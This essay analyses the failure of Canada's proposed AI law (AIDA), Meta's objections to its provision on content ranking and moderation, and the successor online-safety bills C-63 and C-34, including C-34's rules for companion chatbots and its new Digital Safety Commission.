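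In July 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice that providers of general-purpose AI could sign to help show that they complied with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed. Meta refused, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act, much the same complaint it had made about AIDA. The code was voluntary and the Act applied to Meta either way, but the refusal suggests that Meta's support for international alignment depended on the content of the rules.

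Curran was right that international rules were unsettled and that a detailed Canadian law might have ended up differing from them. But the rules were still unsettled in 2026, so waiting for them to settle would have delayed the law at least that long. Two days before Curran testified, Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher at the Université de Montréal, said that an imperfect law with adaptable regulations was better than no law or a long delay, according to the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology's *Evidence Number 108* (2024). He also rejected Rick Perkins's suggestion that the general-purpose provisions went too far.

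### Independent critics of class 4

Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, objected to class 4 before Meta did, in October 2023, as soon as the minister's first letter became public. In *Canada Plans to Regulate Search and Social Media Use of Artificial Intelligence*, he wrote that most of the list resembled the EU's, but that content moderation and ranking did not belong beside bias in hiring or the use of AI by police. He thought Canada would be an outlier compared with the EU and the US, and that the nearest parallel appeared to be China, though he said the question needed more comparative study.

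Geist's best argument was political. During the debate on Bill C-11, the government had insisted that it would not regulate algorithms, but class 4 would have regulated them far more extensively than that bill. The government was now asking, in one line of a list, for a power it had denied wanting, and it had not yet released the legal text. Geist's comparison with Europe was weaker because it left out both the DSA and the European Parliament's vote that June.

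Barry Sookman, a lawyer at McCarthy Tétrault, made a broader case against the amendments in a 2024 paper for the Macdonald-Laurier Institute, an Ottawa think tank. His best argument was that the amendments declared whole classes of systems high-impact without requiring any risk of harm, so nobody had to show that the benefits of regulating a given system exceeded the costs.

Sookman added that just inserting the word "harm" would not help, because AIDA's definition was broad enough to include the slightest psychological injury, possibly even hurt feelings. Meta's undefined threshold of material harm had the same weakness.

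Sookman wanted Canada to wait and follow its larger trading partners. He also objected that one department would write the rules, enforce them and order systems shut down, with no right of appeal. His warning that bad AI policy risked "a third world economic collapse" was considerably exaggerated, but some people who wanted a stronger law shared his concern about the department's powers.

### The case for regulating feeds

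Sam Andrey, managing director of The Dais, a policy institute at Toronto Metropolitan University, came closest to defending class 4. In November 2023 he told the committee he was "pleasantly surprised" that AIDA might address harms from recommender systems, according to openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #94 for Industry, Science and Technology*. He reasoned that the promised online safety bill might never pass, or might deal mainly with material such as child sexual exploitation and terrorist content. AIDA could then cover the way algorithms amplify other harmful content.

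Andrey's support was conditional. He said any regulation of speech through AIDA would have to make companies consider freedom of expression, and he preferred fact-checks and labels to removing misinformation. As a reason to regulate moderation, he said automated filters aimed at Hamas were catching legitimate pro-Palestinian expression, and Canadians had no equivalent of the DSA's right to an explanation and an appeal. Meta's brief presented class 4 as a threat to speech, but such a right would help users whose posts a platform wrongly removes. The amendments let users comment but gave them no right of appeal.

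Ignacio Cofone, a law professor at McGill University, wanted AIDA to recognize harm to groups and to democracy. He told the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology that the bill's definition of harm missed the damage from misinformation that polarizes voters and from the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. Cofone was discussing the definition of harm rather than class 4 in particular, but his amendment would have given class 4 the legal basis it lacked for dealing with the effects on society that the department had used to justify that class.

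OpenMedia, a digital rights group, reached a similar conclusion but was harsher in its criticism. In March 2024, it joined two other organizations and six individuals in sending the committee a set of amendments. *AIDA Priority Recommendations Package* (Balsillie, Clement and colleagues, 2024) called AIDA "fundamentally broken" and recommended that Parliament split it from the rest of Bill C-27 and send it back for public consultation. It offered amendments only in case the committee went ahead with AIDA anyway.

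Balsillie and colleagues said the amplification of misinformation was among the problems that would remain even if the committee adopted all their amendments, because it might fall outside AIDA's definitions of harm and biased output. They wanted human rights impact assessments for every AI system, with more thorough assessments for riskier systems. This requirement would have applied well beyond class 4, including to Curran's camping shop. Their best argument was that AI can harm groups as well as individuals, and that this harm falls most heavily on people who are already marginalized.

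They nevertheless agreed with the critics on the other side on some points. Like Sookman, they objected that the bill set no criteria for the original high-impact list. Matthew Hatfield, OpenMedia's executive director, had also warned the committee that Canada should not act alone, but he feared that it would permit harms that other countries prevented, while Meta feared that it would regulate too much.

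Andrey, OpenMedia and Catherine Régis, a law professor at the Université de Montréal, all wanted the commissioner's office to be more independent of the department, and Sookman criticized the amendments for failing to achieve this. Curran also liked the idea of an independent commissioner, which would have addressed part of Meta's fear of government influence over speech while leaving someone able to check what companies did.

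The government introduced its online harms bill on 26 February 2024, less than three weeks after Curran had told the committee that content rules belonged there. Curran responded that Meta looked forward to collaborating with lawmakers. The Logic's *Meta, child safety advocates cautiously welcome Online Harms Act* described this reaction as cautiously optimistic. The bill's maximum penalty was 6% of global revenue, double AIDA's ordinary maximum of 3%. It covered seven kinds of harmful content, including child sexual abuse material, hatred and incitement to violence. It did not cover misinformation, so it left much of the gap that Andrey had hoped AIDA would fill.

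## The end of the bill and what replaced it, 2024 to 2026

INDU heard its last witnesses on Bill C-27 on 14 February 2024, a week after Curran testified. It began clause-by-clause review on 8 April but never reached AIDA. Mondaq's *Download Bill C-27 timeline of developments* (2024), a law-firm chronology, counts 11 amendments the committee had considered by November: eight from the Conservatives, two from the government and one from the New Democrats. The committee never voted on class 4, so it never became part of the bill.

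### Stuck on clause 2

AIDA came last in the bill, and the committee started with clause 2, which contained the entire new privacy act for businesses. According to Gowling WLG, a Canadian law firm, the proposed privacy tribunal became divisive. Ryan Williams, a Conservative, moved to abolish it and let the Privacy Commissioner impose penalties directly. The House of Commons' *Minutes of Proceedings* (2024) show members still debating his amendment on 26 September, more than five months after they began.

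Champagne publicly accused the opposition of slowing the bill down. Perkins responded with a motion in which he accused Liberal members of filibustering, or talking to prevent a vote, in five of the ten clause-by-clause meetings. He withdrew the motion, but the committee agreed to write to Champagne and urge him to be more careful in his public comments about its work.

Perkins's accusation is plausible. The opposition won another vote that morning by six to five, so the Liberals had reason to put off a vote on the tribunal. But the Conservatives also used up time at the meeting, which lasted an hour and three-quarters. Perkins proposed a four-meeting study of the government's electric vehicle strategy, and the committee rejected it.

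The committee had already set the bill aside from 29 May until September, and it had other work, including a study of credit card practices. A proposal that month, recorded on openparliament.ca, would have brought members back to Bill C-27 on 21 October and kept them on it until they finished. Instead, the committee confirmed on 21 November that the bill would wait until at least February 2025.

That day Masse asked, "where the hell are the amendments from the government on Bill C-27?" Perkins told the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology that Champagne had asked the opposition parties in the autumn what it would take to pass the bill. Perkins said that they had told him, and that Champagne had promised to return with changes to the tribunal and the AI part but had not done so.

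### How the Conservatives used class 4

Conservative members raised class 4 as soon as clause-by-clause review began, at meeting 116, although the committee was still far from reaching AIDA. The issue came up because the government wanted to call the bill's existing schedule "Schedule 1", since its AIDA amendments would add a Schedule 2. Perkins argued that members could not consider one without the other, and then read class 4 aloud.

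He told the Liberals that "Schedule 2 allows the government to moderate content Canadians can see online," according to openparliament.ca. He was right that class 4 would have let the government regulate how platforms designed and used their ranking systems, but he treated that as a power over individual posts, which the amendments did not give. Curran had made a more careful version of this argument in February.

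Brad Vis, another Conservative, asked which department had written Schedule 2. Mark Schaan, a senior official in Champagne's department, replied that his department had drafted the amendments with the Department of Justice, according to openparliament.ca.

It is hard to say how a vote on class 4 would have gone. The September votes suggest that the government needed the support of either Masse or Garon to add the class to the bill, so the Conservatives needed both to keep it out. Neither had committed to supporting class 4, but Meta could not count on them to oppose it, because they had challenged Curran more sharply about Meta's motives than any other members had.

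### Prorogation, then an election

On 6 January 2025 Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced that he would resign, and the Governor General prorogued Parliament at his request. That ended the session, so Bill C-27 died on the order paper with every other unfinished government bill.

The January prorogation killed Bill C-27. The House can vote to revive a bill in a new session of the same Parliament, at the stage it had reached, but the dissolution of Parliament on 23 March ended that possibility. Mark Carney, whom the Liberals had chosen as leader two weeks earlier, called an election that day for 28 April. Some accounts wrongly attribute the bill's death to the election, and one article on Mondaq misdates the prorogation to 5 January.

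An earlier privacy reform bill, introduced in 2020, had died the same way when the government called the 2021 election (DLA Piper, *Canadian privacy and AI horizon shifts again*, 2025).

### Why AIDA failed

The political crisis determined when the bill died, but AIDA was in trouble long before. In September 2024 Yoshua Bengio, who had urged INDU to pass it, said it was "probably not going to go through" (Hemmadi, 2024, *Yoshua Bengio says proposed federal AI law stalling is ‘unfortunate’*). Even if the committee had finished by Christmas, the bill would still have needed to pass two more stages in the House and the entire Senate process, with an election due by October 2025.

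In *The Death of Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act*, Attard-Frost (2025) blames much of the bill's failure on how the government wrote it. She argues that the government developed AIDA largely in private with selected industry representatives and left out workers, marginalized communities and civil society. The Assembly of First Nations told INDU that a lawsuit was likely because the government had not consulted First Nations on the drafting. The Canadian Labour Congress wanted the act rethought around human, labour and privacy rights.

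Meta and the other three companies at the February hearing said the government had not consulted them either. This lack of consultation helps explain why AIDA had so few committed supporters, but not why the committee spent months on a privacy tribunal.

Bundling AIDA with privacy law explains that better. In 2023 Catherine Fortin LeFaivre of the Canadian Chamber of Commerce warned that AI would hold up the privacy reforms, according to IT World Canada's *Opposition still demands full wording of planned federal privacy, AI laws*. She noted that five of the eight amendments Champagne had promised concerned AIDA. But in committee, a dispute about privacy kept members from ever reaching AI.

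Her warning was still partly right, since by Perkins's account the opposition also wanted changes to the AI part before it would let the bill proceed. In the autumn of 2024, a Bloc Québécois member criticized the Liberals in the House for refusing to split the bill (openparliament.ca), and Masse told INDU he had a proposal ready to split it. A split would probably have helped the privacy act, but it might not have saved AIDA, because the Bloc member wanted the split partly so that Parliament could examine AI properly.

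*Missed opportunities in AI regulation* (Brandusescu and Sieber, 2025) also treats delay as the immediate cause of AIDA's death, and attributes that delay to a series of missed opportunities. The government contributed to the delay long before the committee did. The bill took ten months to pass second reading and another five to reach its first committee hearing, and committee members then had to wait for the text of the AIDA amendments.

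### Did Meta's objections matter?

There is no direct evidence that they did. The committee did not vote on any of Meta's proposals. Champagne never presented the further changes to AIDA that Perkins described, so nobody can tell whether he would have dropped or narrowed class 4.

At most, Meta gave the bill's opponents a useful witness, and even this influence is difficult to separate from other people's. Perkins himself drew the comparison with Bill C-11 at the February hearing, and when he returned to class 4 in April, the authorities he cited were Barry Sookman and the department's deputy minister. Geist's criticism also came before Meta's testimony.

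Industry opposition in general may have mattered more, since companies and business groups kept telling members that the bill was out of step with other countries. But unions, First Nations and civil liberties groups were also attacking it, for different reasons. The end of the bill gave Meta what it wanted on class 4, audits and general-purpose AI, though it hadn't won the argument on any of them. It also left Canada without the general AI law that Curran had said would be a good idea.

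### Bill C-63 and Meta's preferred alternative

Bill C-63, the online harms bill of February 2024, was the kind of law where Curran had said content rules belonged. It would have required social media companies to design their services with children's safety in mind and to reduce users' risk of seeing seven kinds of harmful content. Companies would have had to remove two of these kinds, child sexual abuse material and intimate images shared without consent, within 24 hours. A new Digital Safety Commission would have enforced these duties.

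This law suited feeds better than AIDA did. It named the harms it was meant to reduce. Its duty concerned what users were exposed to, so a company could hardly have complied without considering how it ranked content as well as what it removed.

Meta's response was consistent with what it had told INDU. After cautiously welcoming the bill, Curran told the House ethics committee that Meta supported its provisions on platforms. That is evidence that her February argument was more than a way to remove class 4, particularly since the bill carried heavier penalties. The evidence is limited, however, because Meta's own rules already prohibited much of the content in question and the bill left out misinformation.

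The controversial part of Bill C-63 was its proposed hate speech changes to the Criminal Code and the Canadian Human Rights Act, which a wide range of groups opposed, rather than its platform provisions. On 4 December 2024, Justice Minister Arif Virani agreed to separate those changes from the rest of the bill, as Geist (2024) had been urging since two days after it appeared. The prorogation a month later ended Bill C-63 too.

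Sam Andrey worried that an online safety bill might never pass, and Bill C-63 never passed. Curran's argument about which law should contain the rules was sound, but following it in 2024 would still have left Canada with no rules for feeds.

### AI policy under Carney

The Carney government did not bring AIDA back. Evan Solomon, whom Carney appointed in May 2025 as Canada's first minister for AI, said soon afterwards that Ottawa would focus less on warnings and regulation and more on making sure the economy benefited. In June 2026 the government released a national strategy, "AI for All", and introduced a new bill on privacy reform, which had previously been in the same bill as AIDA.

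Some policy researchers supported the change of direction. In *Canada Cannot Compete on AI Regulation, but It Can Coordinate It*, Stevenson and da Mota question whether AIDA was ever the right approach for Canada and argue that the government should coordinate its existing rules before writing new ones. Their position is closer to Amazon Web Services' in 2024 than to Meta's.

### What Bill C-34 would require of feeds

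Feeds and chatbots were the exception to this lighter approach. On 10 June 2026 the government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, which keeps Bill C-63's seven categories of harmful content, according to Blakes' *Canada's Digital Safety Act*.

According to Osler's *Bill C-34 at a glance* (2026), the bill would apply to social media services that pass a user threshold set by regulation or that the cabinet designates. Those services would have to take "adequate" measures to reduce users' exposure to harmful content, give users tools to block others and report posts, and label certain AI-generated content. The bill would bring back Bill C-63's 24-hour takedown rule, with notice and an appeals process. Companies would not have to search their services for harmful content, although regulations could require technology that blocks uploads of child sexual abuse material.

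The bill avoids several of the problems that Meta and others found in class 4. It has a size threshold, which regulations will set, and it excludes private messages. A separate category for other online services leaves out sites whose main purpose is selling goods or providing search results. This would exclude the camping shop Curran mentioned and, apparently, Google's search engine, which class 4 covered by name.

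The bill covers ranking less explicitly than class 4 did. In explaining the need for the law, the Government of Canada's *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act* cites recommendation systems, engagement-based feeds, autoplay and endless scrolling as features that can amplify harmful content. But the bill would require companies to reduce exposure to such content and leave them to work out what that means for their algorithms. Each company would have to explain its measures in a digital safety plan, submit the plan to the regulator and publish it. The plan would include figures on the content the company had moderated and the user reports it had received.

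Bill C-34 does not require platforms to remove hate speech, for example, but MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) predicts that safety plans will at least have to keep algorithms from promoting it. Critics worry that large fines will push companies to remove too much. Meta made a similar argument about class 4, but the argument is stronger here because Bill C-34 defines categories of harmful speech. The definitions also make the pressure to remove speech easier for Parliament to see and debate, which is what Curran said she wanted.

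### Chatbots

The bill would regulate publicly available AI chatbots that can simulate a sustained, human-like relationship. An operator would have to reduce the risk that its chatbot produces harmful content. If a user expressed suicidal thoughts or an intention to kill or seriously hurt someone, the chatbot would have to break off the conversation at once and direct the user to a crisis service with a human available.

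Operators would also have to guard against behaviour such as passing the chatbot off as a person or a licensed professional, encouraging self-harm, and using manipulative techniques to build an emotional attachment that could cut a user off from other people or from reality. Their safety plans would have to set out any criteria they use for reporting dangerous users to the police.

Bill C-34 regulates the company that runs a chatbot and focuses on how the chatbot treats users, whereas AIDA's rules for general-purpose AI applied first to whoever released the system. If another business built a companion app on one of Meta's Llama models, the duties would presumably fall on that business. Meta would be responsible for chatbots it runs itself, if they meet the bill's definition and threshold.

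### The Digital Safety Commission

A new Digital Safety Commission would enforce the act. It could summon witnesses, demand records, hold hearings and order a company to change its practices, and the Federal Court could enforce its orders. The commission could also accredit outside researchers and order companies to give them data, which AIDA would not have provided for.

According to Osler, the commission could enter premises under a warrant to check compliance. That would address the strongest part of Meta's complaint about AIDA's audits. The commission would also be a separate body, unlike AIDA's commissioner.

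Administrative penalties could reach $10 million or 3% of the corporate group's global revenue, whichever is greater. The 3% rate is half the top rate in Bill C-63. Offences such as defying a commission order could bring fines of up to $20 million or 5% of that revenue.

Much else depends on regulations, including which services the act covers. Geist (2026) writes in *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* that the bill leaves dozens of important questions to regulations, and that one MP defended this by claiming that answering them all would take a 1,500-page bill. Members of Parliament had also complained in 2023 about how much AIDA left to regulations.

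### Meta's response

Meta's public comments on Bill C-34 have mostly concerned age restrictions. The government intends to bar children under 16 from having social media accounts, but the commission could exempt a service with adequate safeguards. When the bill appeared, a Meta spokesperson called such bans "counterproductive" but said the company was encouraged that the government seemed to recognize that services could protect teenagers adequately. The spokesperson added that Meta was still assessing the details.

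Meta also objects to checking ages itself, and had been lobbying on this since at least the autumn of 2025. Curran told the House heritage committee that autumn that Meta did not want to collect users' identification, according to The Logic's *Meta calls for app stores to check users’ ages*. She said Apple and Google already receive information about users' ages when they set up their phones, and could pass it on to apps. CKOM, a Saskatchewan radio station, noted that this would shift the burden from Meta to those two companies.

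The privacy concern is still real. MediaPolicy.ca expects platforms to verify most adults' ages from their search and posting history, but anyone who seems close to 16 would have to supply photo identification or a face scan. The Logic reported that Ottawa is also considering its own optional age-checking service.

In these statements Meta did not repeat its 2024 argument that regulating feeds amounts to government control of what people see. This is consistent with Curran's position that such rules belong in a law of this kind, but the bill contains so little about ranking that Meta has not yet had much to object to.

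### Where Bill C-34 stands

The bill went to the heritage committee after several days of debate in October 2026, and hearings began in mid-November. Marc Miller, the minister responsible, testified on 1 December. Conservatives questioned him about censorship, as they had questioned officials about class 4. Miller said afterwards that he was open to "reasonable" amendments but that the bill already protected free expression (Karadeglija, 2026, *Government open to amending digital safety bill*).

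Geist testified the same day. His opening remarks, reproduced in *Fixing the Safe Social Media Act* (Geist, 2026), covered the ban for under-16s, the many matters left to regulation, and how to address online hate without censorship. The ban could face a challenge under the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms. France's Constitutional Council struck down a similar ban for under-15s in August.

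As of 5 December, the heritage committee had one day of testimony left and was due to consider amendments in the new year. The current government, unlike the one that introduced AIDA, has a majority, so it can decide which amendments pass. Emily Laidlaw, a law professor at the University of Calgary, wants the bill to state expressly that safety plans must deal with recommender systems, content moderation and addictive design, which would bring it closer to class 4. Miller did not say at the committee whether he would accept her proposal.
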